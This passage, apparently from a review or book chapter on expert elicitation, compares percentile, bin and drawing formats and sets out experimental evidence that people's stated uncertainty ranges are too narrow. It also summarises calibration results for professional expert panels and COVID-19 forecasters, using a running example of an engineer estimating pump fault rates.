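Zhu and colleagues collected some percentile answers that did not rise from the first to the last. Some respondents gave the values in reverse order. Others gave values that rose and then fell like a bell curve, such as 5, 25, 50, 25 and 5. They had probably tried to draw the distribution, or entered a probability in each box instead of an exchange rate. The later version of the paper confirms that errors and signs of confusion were more common with percentiles than with bins.

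The design of the forms may explain part of the difference. The bin form showed a running total and reminded respondents that their probabilities had to add up to 100. The percentile form had five boxes next to five percentages. A percentile form could just as easily reject answers in the wrong order. Zhu and colleagues call for better forms and instructions.

Sorting the answers afterwards is a poor remedy. The bell-shaped answers above would become 5, 5, 25, 25 and 50, which are still not the respondent's percentiles. Deleting out-of-order responses is safer but can discard a lot of data. In one online experiment that asked for seven percentiles in a row, only about 40% of the responses were in a consistent order.

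Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, cite recent evidence that people whose probabilities are more consistent with each other also tend to be more accurate. They developed a questionnaire to measure this coherence. Coherent answers can still be wrong, for example if an engineer gives five correctly ordered percentiles for the wrong pump.

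Experts rarely give percentiles out of order in a session run by an analyst. When the engineer finds the quartiles by splitting ranges into two equally likely parts, the 25th percentile has to be below the median. The ordering errors in these experiments therefore mainly matter for unsupervised questionnaires, including those that experts fill in by email.

### Experiments in which the right distribution is known

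*Supplementary material 2*, the MRC team's plan for its experiments, objects to tests based on facts and forecasts because a wrong answer about an exchange rate, for example, may come from a wrong belief or from a question that failed to draw out a sound one. The alternative is to control what participants know, so that the researchers can work out the distribution participants ought to give.

The MRC team planned to recruit 64 medical, nursing and midwifery students to play a game in which they treated imaginary patients with one of two pills. Each day, a student chose a pill and saw how many of that day's patients recovered. The number of patients varied from 6 to 13 a day, which made it hard to calculate the success rate by counting. Afterwards, the student gave a distribution for the share of the whole population that the better pill would cure. Students could earn up to about £25 on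 top of a £15 fee by dropping the worse pill early and giving accurate distributions.

Every student first saw a tiny trial in which the better pill had worked for two patients out of three. Suppose a student starts with no view, sees that trial, and then sees 60 of 90 patients recover. If the success rate is the same every day, Bayes' rule gives a distribution with a mean of 0.66 and a 50% range of about 0.63 to 0.70. The researchers can compare the student's answer with this whole distribution, whereas with a real forecast they would have only one outcome to compare it with.

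In this experiment, mentioned earlier, the team found percentiles and counters about equally accurate. The students who gave percentiles did so by halving ranges, which produces only the middle three of the five, so the experiment did not test whether people can state a 5th or 95th percentile.

The main measure of accuracy was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It isn't symmetrical, and under the plan's wording, a bell curve with the right centre but twice the right width scores 0.81, while one with half the right width scores 0.32. Overconfidence is therefore penalised less than excessive caution, whereas an analyst who worries about narrow priors would want the opposite. The team also planned to compare the variances of the two distributions, which would reveal overconfidence directly.

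The formats performed much less evenly in the online experiment with seven percentiles, published in 2014. Its 619 participants saw 100 numbers between 1 and 10, each for 0.6 seconds, then imagined another 100 drawn from the same source. One group showed what the new draw would look like by placing 100 markers in ten columns on screen. Another imagined the new numbers ordered from smallest to largest and gave the values of the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th. Other groups gave an average or a range.

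The percentiles people stated were off by an average of 2.09 units, compared with 0.94 for the percentiles the researchers read off the drawings. About 26% of the stated values were exactly right, compared with 49% of those from the drawings. When the researchers showed the same numbers in a different order, the stated percentiles changed three times as much as those from the drawings. Ranges that should have covered 80% of the numbers covered about 48% when people stated percentiles and 82% when they drew.

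People who gave percentiles in the wrong order accounted for about four-fifths of the gap in accuracy between percentile questions and drawings. Without their answers, the average error was 26% larger with percentiles than with drawings. This comparison is biased in favor of percentiles, because it keeps only the careful 40% of the percentile group but everyone in the drawing group. Still, it suggests that percentile answers would have been much more accurate if the form had caught those in the wrong order.

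The task also suited drawing unusually well. The participants had just seen a set of whole numbers, and the screen had a column for each one, so they only had to reproduce how often each number had appeared. The pump engineer, however, has never seen a set of long-run fault rates for this pump, and has to judge how uncertain one unknown number is.

### Fixed values, wheels and drawing tools

Abbas and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, tested the two kinds of question in a form closer to an analyst's interview, using a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector whose size represents a probability. A sector fixed at 5% serves the same purpose as the bag of 20 balls in the pump session. If the rate were fixed at 140 instead, the engineer would judge the probability of a rate at or below 140. A perfectly coherent engineer would give the same curve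 with either kind of question.

Fixing the values had a "slight but consistent" advantage. The answers were more often in the right order, and the estimated percentiles were more accurate and more precise. The method was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it. The advantage is too small to justify giving up percentiles when an analyst needs them for scoring, but it counts against the idea that percentiles are the most natural way for people to express uncertainty.

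The tool on the screen can matter more than this. Crosetto and de Haan (2023), in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, showed 372 online participants a series of distributions and paid them to copy each one in 15 or 45 seconds. Each person used one of four tools. The first, "Click-and-Drag", let them draw a curve by placing points. The second and third had them set a slider or type a number for each bin. The fourth, modelled on one from the forecasting site Metaculus, started with a bell curve and had three handles to move, widen or skew it.

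The score was 100% for a perfect copy, and putting 10% of the probability in the wrong bin cost 20 points.

| Tool | 7 bins | 15 bins | 30 bins | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a curve | 68.5% | 61.6% | 51.8% | 60.6% |
| Sliders | 70.5% | 52.3% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| Typed numbers | 64.5% | 43.3% | 20.0% | 42.8% |
| Three handles | 48.3% | 46.5% | 47.5% | 47.4% |

Overall, drawing beat the other tools by between 0.41 and 0.59 standard deviations, a moderate effect. But with seven bins, the sliders were just as good. The drawing tool's advantage came from the trials with many bins, where people using sliders or text boxes ran out of time. An expert with an afternoon to fill six or seven bins would probably lose little by typing the numbers.

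Effort also affected the results. Nearly everyone who had the three handles did little or nothing on more than three of the 24 screens, perhaps because the starting curve already earned them some money. Crosetto and de Haan designed the drawing tool, but they registered their predictions in advance. They did not test percentile questions, and their participants copied a visible shape, which doesn't require any beliefs.

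They also asked for a real forecast, two weeks ahead, of the highest temperature in New York on 4 July 2022. About 8.5% of the people with sliders and 6.7% of those who typed put all their probability in a single two-degree bin. Nobody who drew a curve or used the handles did so. An analyst who saw only the answers might have blamed overconfidence, but some of these people probably just wanted to avoid filling in 31 bins.

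### Why the results differ

The experiments' results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. Zhu and colleagues measured how well a format separates respondents, while Abbas and colleagues and the 2014 experiment measured how good the answers were. Bins can both improve the answers and hide differences between respondents by ruling out implausible answers. For example, a form that shows only plausible exchange rates stops an ignorant respondent from writing 300, which improves the answer but makes the respondent's ignorance harder to detect.

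Zhu and colleagues used a different scoring rule for each format, so they could not compare scores to settle which gives more accurate forecasts. Budescu and Du faced the same difficulty with calibration in *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments* (2007), because an analyst checks a probability by how often events given that probability happen, and a range by how often it contains the true value. They therefore had the same people judge the same stocks in both formats, with identical information.

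People tend to like bins, counters and drawing, but their opinions of a format are a weak guide to its accuracy. Crosetto and de Haan's participants found the sliders as easy to understand as the drawing tool, but the copies they made with the sliders were 11.5 points worse.

The choice of format therefore depends on what the question is for. The evidence favours percentiles for calibration questions, which are used to find out which experts to trust. However, Zhu and colleagues scored the five answers together, so their results do not show how much the quartiles contributed. For the quantity that needs a prior, no format has clearly performed better than the others among experts who have had training and help from an analyst.

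An analyst can also use both kinds of question and check the answers against each other. After the engineer has given the five percentiles for the pump, the analyst could ask for the chance of a rate above 100. An answer of 30% would contradict the 75th percentile of 75, which leaves at most 25% for all higher rates, so the engineer would have to revise one of the two. An answer of 13% would be consistent with the percentiles and would favour the lognormal curve over the piecewise-uniform distribution, under which the chance is 17%.

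## Experiments on why stated ranges are too narrow

People can give consistent answers and still state ranges that are far too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa ran the best-known experiment on this, in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1969). Graduate business students at Harvard gave the 1st, 25th, 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles for ten quantities that they could only guess at, such as US egg production in 1965. The five-percentile format uses almost the same questions, but with the 5th and 95th percentiles instead of the 1st and 99th.

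Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992) report in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that 46% of the true values in the first group fell outside the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile. Only 2% should have. The 50% ranges contained 33% of the true values. The remaining 21% fell between the quartiles and the outer percentiles, where 48% should have fallen.

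Three other groups saw their results after the first ten questions, and Alpert and Raiffa implored them: "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" On the next set of questions, the share of true values outside the outer range fell from 34% to 19%, and the share inside the 50% range rose from 34% to 44%. Longer training helped more. In an experiment described in *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), 22 students answered 18 questions in each of four sessions and received extensive feedback after each session. The share of true values outside the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile fell from 39% to 12%, which was still six times the expected 2%.

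Other attempts to help had little effect or made things worse. In one experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, the researchers urged students to check that half the probability lay between their quartiles. Analysts often use this check, including in the pump session. Most students who changed their answers made the range narrower, and only 25% of the true values fell inside it. In another experiment, each question came with years of past data, such as quarterly consumer prices. On 11 of the 14 questions, the true value lay between the lowest and highest past figures, so students could have included it by giving those figures as their 1st and 99th percentiles. Across all 14 questions, 42% of the true values fell outside the students' 1st to 99th percentile ranges.

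The results also depend on the questions. Selvidge (1975) asked students questions such as how many of their fellow students preferred Scotch to bourbon. About half of the true values fell inside the 50% ranges, as they should, and 7% to 10% fell outside the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile. Alpert and Raiffa's students had also done much better on two questions of this kind than on the other eight.

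In *Overconfidence in Estimation*, Block and Harper (1991) had 100 psychology students give 50% ranges for familiar quantities, such as the height of a soft-drink can, and unfamiliar ones, such as the area of Singapore. The ranges contained 49% of the familiar values and 29% of the unfamiliar ones. The students gave wider ranges for unfamiliar quantities, but not wide enough to make up for their larger errors. The upper limit was typically 1.7 times the lower one for familiar quantities and 3.6 times for unfamiliar ones, while the typical error grew from a factor of 3.3 to a factor of 6.5.

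Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and most of the questions were about subjects they didn't know well. An engineer who has worked on similar pumps may be more like the students estimating the height of a can than those estimating the area of Singapore. Some professionals are also much better calibrated than these students.

### One range or two separate bounds

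Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found that the wording of the question affects how often people's ranges contain the truth. Some people gave a single range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Others gave a value they were 90% sure was too low and, separately, one they were 90% sure was too high. In both cases the endpoints should be the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the ranges should be the same. The single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and the separate bounds 57%.

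Soll and Klayman also found that some ranges were only 40% as wide as they should have been. If people's errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range that narrow would contain the truth 39% of the time, which is how often single ranges contained it.

In another of their experiments, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020, *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*) asked people for a median as well as the two bounds. The hit rate was about the same whether people gave the median before, between or after the bounds.

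Soll and Klayman suggest that separate questions make people search their knowledge twice and find a wider range of evidence, and Hu and Simmons (2023) repeat this explanation. *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) provides some support for it. One group stated both bounds, a second stated only lower bounds and a third only upper bounds. The ranges between the second and third groups' answers were wider than the first group's ranges.

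The five-percentile format already has this advantage, because each percentile is a separate question. But 57% is still short of 80%, so separate questions remove less than half of the shortfall.

### Ranges that ignore the requested confidence

For the outer two questions, Alpert and Raiffa asked some students for the 1st and 99th percentiles and others for more extreme values. If the students had understood the difference, the more extreme questions would have produced much wider ranges and far fewer misses.

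| Outer values requested | Share of true values that should fall outside | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| Lowest and highest possible values | 0% | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high values | Close to 0% | 38% |

Teigen and Jørgensen found that people gave ranges of about the same width across a wide variety of requested confidence levels, whether the instructions used numbers or words. They also asked people afterwards how likely their own ranges were to contain the true value. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports that people who had given 90% ranges for quantities such as the population of Spain put this chance much lower, for example at 50%.

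In Budescu and Du's study of investors, 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide. People would produce this pattern if they had roughly one range in mind and gave it whatever probability they were asked for. However, in Selvidge's experiment, students who were asked for more extreme percentiles did give wider ranges. The true value fell outside the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile 24% of the time, and outside the range from the 1st to the 99th 10% of the time.

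The gaps between the 5th and 25th percentiles and between the 75th and 95th are therefore the least trustworthy parts of the five-percentile format. Each should contain 20% of the probability. But if the engineer has only one range in mind, they may just pick a 5th percentile somewhat below the 25th and a 95th somewhat above the 75th, because the answers have to be in order.

If the errors in Alpert and Raiffa's first group of students followed a normal distribution, their 50% ranges needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to contain the intended share of true values, and their ranges from the 1st to the 99th percentile about 3.1 times as wide. An analyst could have done better by ignoring the outer percentiles and fitting a normal curve to the quartiles. The curve's 98% range would have contained about 86% of the true values, or 70% if the errors had the very heavy tails of a Cauchy distribution,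 compared with 54% for the students' own 98% ranges.

This supports O'Hagan's preference for the median and quartiles. But the quartiles were also too close together, so a curve fitted to them would still have been too narrow. The analyst would also lose anything the expert knows about the tails, such as the engineer's knowledge of a seal that fails in batches.

### Stated confidence and probabilities for every bin

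IDEA's four-step question may better suit people who have a range in mind but no particular probability, because they state their own confidence in the range. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tried it with experts and rescaled the answers to 80% ranges, which contained the truth 68.1% of the time. They report an average overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 20.3) and call this a substantial decrease from earlier studies, in a passage quoted in the blog post *How To Survey Confidence*. But the earlier studies used other people and other questions, so the format may not explain all of the decrease.

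Mandel and colleagues asked members of the public the same four questions. Participants were about 74% confident in their ranges on average, and the rescaled 80% ranges contained the truth 62% to 67% of the time. IDEA's rule widens such ranges slightly too little for a bell curve, but a well-calibrated 74% range would still contain the truth about 78% of the time after rescaling. Most of the shortfall from 80% therefore came from the participants' own answers.

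Another approach, used by Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), is to divide all possible values into bins, ask for the probability of each bin, and work out a 90% range from the answers. In the first experiment in Haran's dissertation, the same people answered in three formats, and the ranges from the bins contained the truth significantly more often than stated 90% ranges or separate 5th and 95th percentiles. The bins still performed better when Haran changed their number and the span of values they covered.

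A much smaller experiment from the 1970s gave a similar result. Groups of seven to nine students either stated percentiles or judged the probability that a quantity exceeded each of five given values, such as a Canadian population of 25 million. True values fell outside the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile 34% of the time when students stated percentiles and 5% of the time when they judged probabilities. The second figure rose to 20% when students gave the probabilities by marking odds on a logarithmic scale. Winkler and colleagues warn that the given values may have steered the students towards the answer. Bin edges chosen by someone who knows the answer can do the same, but an analyst who wants a prior for an unknown fault rate cannot give the engineer edges informed by the answer.

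### Limits first or best guess first

SHELF and IDEA both begin with the extremes, partly so that experts do not stay too close to a best guess. Mandel and colleagues tested this order in three online experiments, with 550 participants in the final analysis. Each participant answered 18 questions about percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones in the head. Half the participants gave their best guess first, and the others gave it after the range and their confidence in it.

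Whether people gave their best guess first or last had no significant effect on the width of their ranges, their confidence or how often the ranges contained the truth. In the three experiments, the rescaled 80% ranges contained the truth 62%, 68% and 61% of the time when the best guess came first, and 68%, 67% and 64% when it came last.

In Mandel and colleagues' experiments, the average error of the best guess was lower with the range first in all nine comparisons. The overall difference was between 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points in each experiment, out of an average error of about 21. Mandel and colleagues also doubt that this order improves the best guess, because only one of nine tests found a significant effect. They may be too sceptical, because they chose sample sizes that could detect a medium-sized effect, and this one is small. An analyst who starts with the limits probably loses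 nothing and may get a slightly better median, but should not expect wider ranges.

Selvidge's results suggest the opposite. When students gave the median and quartiles before the 1st and 99th percentiles, 8% of the true values fell outside the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile, compared with 16% when they gave those two percentiles first.

### Anchoring on a best guess

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1974 that people start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it when they set the limits of their range. Block and Harper quote an imaginary example in which someone estimates how many cars the United States imported in 1968. The person works from the population to the number of cars, then to yearly sales, and arrives at 900,000. The person then adds and subtracts "a few hundred thousand" to get a 98% range, although each step of the calculation could have been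 badly wrong.

Tversky and Kahneman supported their theory by comparing two groups. The first group stated 10th and 90th percentiles, and the ranges between them contained the true value 52% of the time instead of 80%. The second group received typical answers from the first and judged the odds that each was too high. This group was too cautious, giving an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time, as would be expected if people start from even odds and adjust too little.

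Direct tests have given the theory less support. If everyone already starts from a best guess, writing it down should either make no difference or strengthen its effect. Block and Harper found instead that people who had to write down a best guess first were less overconfident. Giving other participants someone else's best guess moved the centre of their ranges towards it, but they were no more overconfident than people given no guess. Neither Soll and Klayman nor Mandel and colleagues found that an early best guess made ranges less accurate. Anchoring clearly moves estimates, but it does not explain why ranges are so narrow.

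### Small samples from memory

A different theory is that people recall a few relevant cases and treat them as if they showed the full spread. Suppose the engineer remembers three similar pumps, with fault rates of 30, 50 and 90, and gives 30 to 90 as the range. If the new pump is no different in kind from those three, its rate is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth. It therefore has only a 50% chance of falling between the lowest and highest remembered rates, whatever the shape of the distribution and whatever confidence level the analyst requested.

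The theory would explain why the requested level matters so little. It also predicts that people do better when they judge a range than when they produce one. If the engineer is asked how likely a given range is to contain the rate, and thinks of three new pumps, the share of them inside the range will be right on average. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that the same ranges contained the truth. The theory also fits Teigen and Jørgensen's finding that participants thought their own 90% ranges were much less than 90% likely to contain the truth.

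The simple version does not easily explain Soll and Klayman's result with separate bounds, because searching memory twice does not by itself raise the hit rate. If the engineer recalled three pumps for the lower bound and three others for the upper bound, each bound would still have a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so the hit rate would stay at about 50%. It would rise to 71% if the engineer used all six pumps for both bounds. It could also rise if a question about low rates brought to mind pumps with especially low rates.

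### Informative answers and random error

People may also give narrow ranges because wide ones are unhelpful. An engineer who puts the fault rate between 1 and 10,000 is almost certainly right, but the range is too wide to be useful to the manufacturer. In the 1990s, Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster argued that people give up some accuracy to be more informative. People who give a 90% range and then say it has a 50% chance of containing the true value may have been trying to be useful.

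If people knowingly state ranges that are too narrow, rewards for accuracy should produce wider ones. But in one of the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, neither course credit nor feedback from a scoring rule changed the number of true values outside students' ranges. In another, six people divided the possible values into three parts they considered equally likely. A few days later, they strongly preferred to bet on the middle part. People who had knowingly made the middle part too narrow would have bet on the others. Six people are too few to settle this, but the result suggests that they believed their own answers.

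Random error can make ranges look too narrow even if their average width is right. Suppose a forecaster's 90% ranges are half as wide as they should be on half the questions and one and a half times as wide on the rest. With bell-shaped errors, the narrow ranges contain the truth 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, for an average of 79%. The wide ranges can gain at most 10 percentage points, which cannot make up for the 31 points the narrow ones lose. The same error lowers the hit rate of 50% ranges only to 48%, so it cannot explain why Alpert and Raiffa's 50% ranges contained only a third of the true values. Soll and Klayman also concluded that random error contributes to low hit rates, but that the main cause is ranges that are too narrow on average.

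### Knowing about one's ignorance but not using it

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, separated two kinds of uncertainty that most earlier experiments could not separate. They asked, for example, how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia spends commuting. Commutes vary, so even someone with complete census data would be uncertain about one worker's commute. Most people are also unsure how commute times are distributed. A well-calibrated answer has to allow for both, so it should be wider than the real distribution.

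In three experiments, participants assigned probabilities to bins. Their distributions were about as concentrated as the real ones, so they had allowed for the variation between commuters but not for their own ignorance of it. They were aware of this ignorance but did not know how to include it in their answers.

If a person's estimate of the average commute is typically off by as much as individual commutes vary around the average, the correct standard deviation is about 1.4 times that of the commutes alone. A 90% range based only on the variation in commutes will then contain the true value only 76% of the time. The pump engineer could make the same mistake by copying the spread of fault rates among similar pumps and ignoring uncertainty about how large that spread is.

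No single explanation accounts for all these results, but small samples and doubts that people have but don't use explain more of them than anchoring does. These two explanations also suggest that an analyst could remedy narrow ranges during a session by asking for more cases and for reasons the first ones might mislead. In an experiment that Winkler and colleagues cite, people who listed reasons for and against their answers became better calibrated, almost entirely because of the reasons against.

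### Widening the ranges afterwards

The statistician Andrew Gelman suggests a simpler correction in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). He proposes that people write down a reasonable range without thinking about its probability, then make it 1.5 times as wide and call that the 50% range. The factor comes from Alpert and Raiffa's result, since under a bell curve, a range with a 33% chance of containing the truth must be made about 1.56 times as wide to have a 50% chance. For positive quantities, Gelman widens the range on a logarithmic scale. If the engineer's 35 to 75 were such a range, the corrected one would be 29 to 91.

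The rule is meant for the person answering, because an analyst usually doesn't know whether the range already allows for overconfidence. If the engineer's original 50% range was well calibrated, the wider one would contain the truth 69% of the time. Alpert and Raiffa thought telling people to widen their ranges was not enough, because results varied so much between people and between questions.

Lichtenstein and colleagues see further problems with correcting experts' answers. The correction has to be estimated from questions as hard as the one that matters, and the corrected numbers may no longer obey the rules of probability. An expert who suspects that the analyst will widen every range may give narrower ones to compensate.

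## Professional experts tested against known answers

The experiments above mostly tested students and members of the public. The largest body of evidence on professionals like the pump engineer is an archive of studies that used Cooke's classical model. Rongen and colleagues analysed 49 such studies completed since 2006, which together had 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. The experts gave 6,864 sets of percentiles in answer to these questions, or about 13 each.

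### Who the experts were and what they answered

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists the studies by subject. Eight deal with how well grants work, mostly grants to enrol children in health insurance, and six deal with volcanoes. Others cover sea-level rise, terrorism, errors by flight crews and air traffic controllers, Asian carp in Lake Erie, and underground cast-iron gas pipes. The panels ranged from four to 48 experts, and nearly half the studies used ten calibration questions. According to *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), the studies since 2006 had more resources, better documentation and a more uniform design than the older ones.

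Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, want test questions to come from the experts' own field and rule out general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice. For example, a panel of 48 experts on food-borne illness had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The answer was 200. A food safety specialist would have some idea of how often beef is contaminated, but would be unlikely to remember this count.

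To write calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues suggest starting from the target question and describing an experiment that would answer it with an unlimited budget. Doing so often brings to mind a similar measurement that someone has already made but not published. This takes deep knowledge of the subject, so they want a specialist on the analyst's team. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, the team spent more time agreeing on the best set of calibration questions than writing them.

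### How often the ranges contained the truth

Only 27% of the 530 experts had a calibration score above 0.05. A perfectly calibrated expert answering ten questions with three percentiles each would score below 0.05 only about 3% of the time, so bad luck explains very few of the low scores. The archive's experts scored badly mainly because too many true values fell outside their 90% ranges.

The calibration scores allow a rough estimate of the experts' hit rate. In Cooke's simulations, a hit rate of 60% led to a score below 0.05 on 54% of ten-question tests. For 73% of experts to score that low, the hit rate would have to be about 51%. Overconfidence is easier to detect on a longer test, so with 13 questions, the archive's average, a hit rate of about 57% would produce the same share of low scores. A typical 90% range in the archive therefore probably contained the truth between 50% and 60%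 of the time. This estimate assumes that all the experts were equally overconfident and ignores any tendency to guess too high or too low, which would also lower the scores.

Older studies had similar results. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, summarise Lin and Bier's analysis of 27 studies in which experienced professionals gave 90% ranges (about 5,000 in total) for questions in their own fields. In every study, fewer than 90% of the ranges contained the true value. The shortfall varied a great deal, and on some questions the ranges were too wide.

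Experts on the same panel also differed widely. Cooke and colleagues report that the best expert's calibration score was generally at least 10,000 times the worst expert's. The ratio is this large because the score falls very quickly as misses accumulate. On ten questions, a factor of 10,000 is roughly the difference between an expert who misses once and one who misses seven or eight times. Most panels had at least one expert who scored above 0.05, and some had two.

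Hit rates varied within a Japanese panel of 21 experts, who answered 16 calibration questions for a study of tectonic hazards to radioactive waste sites. The best expert's 90% ranges contained 14 of the 16 true values (88%), and the second best's contained 12 (75%).

### Whether the differences are more than luck

If luck decided which experts scored well, scores on calibration questions would be no guide to how far to trust each person. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel. They built each imaginary expert by drawing a panel member at random for each question and taking that person's answer, and they continued until they had used every answer and had an imaginary panel of the same size. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies.

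If the real experts differed only by luck, a real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Real panels have higher averages because shuffling mixes a good expert's answers with everyone else's. Most of the resulting imaginary experts are somewhat overconfident, and the calibration score is close to zero even for moderate overconfidence.

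Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. In an update covering 58 studies, 615 experts and 693 questions, Cooke puts the share at between a fifth and a quarter. Shuffling was also less able to reproduce the lowest scores than the highest. There is therefore strong evidence that some experts are consistently excellent, and even stronger evidence that some are consistently bad.

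These results show consistency within one session, where every expert answered a single set of questions, but not that the same people would do well a year later or on another subject. The shuffling test used only the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles because including the quartiles had made no difference to the result in an earlier analysis.

### What the quartiles added

In 17 of the 49 studies, the experts gave all five percentiles. Rongen and colleagues used these studies to test whether the quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles) were worth asking for. Five percentiles describe an expert's beliefs more fully than three, but they take more work to give. If a curve drawn through the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles could predict the quartiles, the analyst could get the same detail by asking for only three.

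Rongen and colleagues hid each expert's 25th and 75th percentiles and fitted a piecewise-uniform distribution and a metalog to the other three. They then checked which percentile each curve assigned to the hidden values. A curve that predicted the expert's answers perfectly would put the stated 25th percentile at 25%.

The pump engineer's answers illustrate the method. Fitted to only 20, 50 and 140, the piecewise-uniform distribution puts the engineer's lower quartile of 35 at the 27.5th percentile, which is close, but it puts the upper quartile of 75 at the 62.5th, 12.5 percentage points too low. The metalog puts the two values at about the 27th and 73rd percentiles, so it predicts both well.

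With real experts, both curves often put the hidden quartiles far from where the experts had put them, and the metalog did worse on average than the piecewise-uniform distribution. The metalog usually put the quartiles too close together, concentrating too much probability in the middle. In a symmetrical metalog fitted to three percentiles, the 50% range is 37% as wide as the 90% range, compared with 56% in a symmetrical piecewise-uniform distribution. The experts' distributions were mostly flatter than the metalog, with thinner tails.

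About 20% of the 25th percentiles were exactly halfway between the 5th and the 50th. The piecewise-uniform distribution is off by only 2.5 percentage points for such an answer, while a symmetrical metalog is off by about 6. These answers therefore account for part of the piecewise-uniform distribution's lead.

They also leave it unclear how the experts chose their numbers. The engineer's 35 is midway between 20 and 50 too, but the engineer reached it by splitting the range below 50 into two equally likely parts. Another expert could have averaged 20 and 50 without thinking about probability, and the analyst could not tell from the numbers which method had been used. The flat distributions are ambiguous in the same way. Some experts may have believed that values near the ends of their ranges were almost as likely as values near the middle, while others may have had only one range in mind and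 fitted all their answers around it.

Rongen and colleagues conclude that asking for more percentiles is the best way to learn the shape of an expert's distribution. Their test shows that the quartiles cannot be worked out from the other three answers. The conclusion depends on this result but needs more support, because the curves would also have failed to predict quartiles that experts had picked at random. A stronger test would compare the quartiles with the true values. If the quartiles were sound, about a quarter of the true values would fall below the 25th percentile and about a quarter above the 75th.

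Rongen and colleagues also tested whether the quartiles help identify the best experts. For each of the 17 studies, they calculated the experts' weights twice, once from all five percentiles and once from three. They used each set of weights to combine the experts' distributions, then scored both combinations on the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The weights based on five percentiles raised the combination's calibration score by an average of 0.008, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between studies was 0.09, so with 17 studies the true average could plausibly be between −0.04 and 0.05.

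In this comparison, the final scoring left out the quartiles, so better quartiles could not raise a combined distribution's score. The comparison tested only whether an expert's quartiles help to predict who will do well on the other three percentiles, and they hardly do. Misses outside the 90% range have a large effect on an expert's score whether or not the analyst includes the quartiles, so both methods tend to favour the same people.

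The quartiles can therefore be nearly useless for ranking a panel and still be useful for describing one expert's beliefs. For the pump, they halved the range of possible means. An analyst who only wants to rank experts could leave them out, and each expert would then give 20 fewer answers on ten calibration questions. But if the analyst then asked for quartiles on the target question, the prior would depend on a kind of answer these experts had not been tested on. When the middle of the distribution matters to the decision, it makes sense to ask for all five percentiles on both the calibration questions and the target question.

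### Engineers forecasting aircraft losses

The closest real case to the pump engineer's comes from the Australian Department of Defence, which was considering an aircraft its forces had never flown. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues describe the study in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*. Engineers and other specialists used IDEA's four-step question to estimate how many of these aircraft Australia would lose, and the analysts rescaled each answer to a 90% range. To test the experts, the department added calibration questions about equipment failures, human error and the weather, and 14 of these questions remained in the analysis.

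The typical expert's 90% ranges contained the true answer on only five of the 14 questions (36%), and the best expert's on 11. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would do well, though the group was too small to rule out a connection.

This is the lowest hit rate for professionals in this section, and flaws in the study probably partly explain it. Several questions asked for ratios, and some experts were unsure which number to divide by which. On another question, an adjustment to the data meant that every answer counted as a miss. Under a bell curve, IDEA's rescaling would also widen a well-calibrated 60% range to one that contained the truth about 79% of the time instead of 90%. Even together, these problems are unlikely to explain a fall from 90% to 36%.

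The results come from only nine people. The department had invited 113, of whom 23 agreed to take part and 20 finished. The analysts then excluded 11 who had seen sources for the calibration questions or already knew them. Some experts had misread the instructions and opened links in the questionnaire that they were supposed to leave closed.

After the first round, the experts discussed their answers and could revise them. Eight of the nine improved, typically by 18 percentage points, but six still had calibration scores below 0.05. Hemming and colleagues credit the discussion, but some of the improvement may have come from clearer questions, because the analysts had also replaced the confusing ratios with ordinary numbers before the second round.

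### Forecasts of COVID-19

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to forecast the course of the pandemic to the end of the year. Most of the experts were statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians or epidemiologists. For each of four questions, respondents gave a best estimate and then a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

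| Question | Outcome | Experts' ranges that contained it | Lay people's ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by the end of 2020 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections by the end of 2020 | About 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 4.55 | 42% | 10% |
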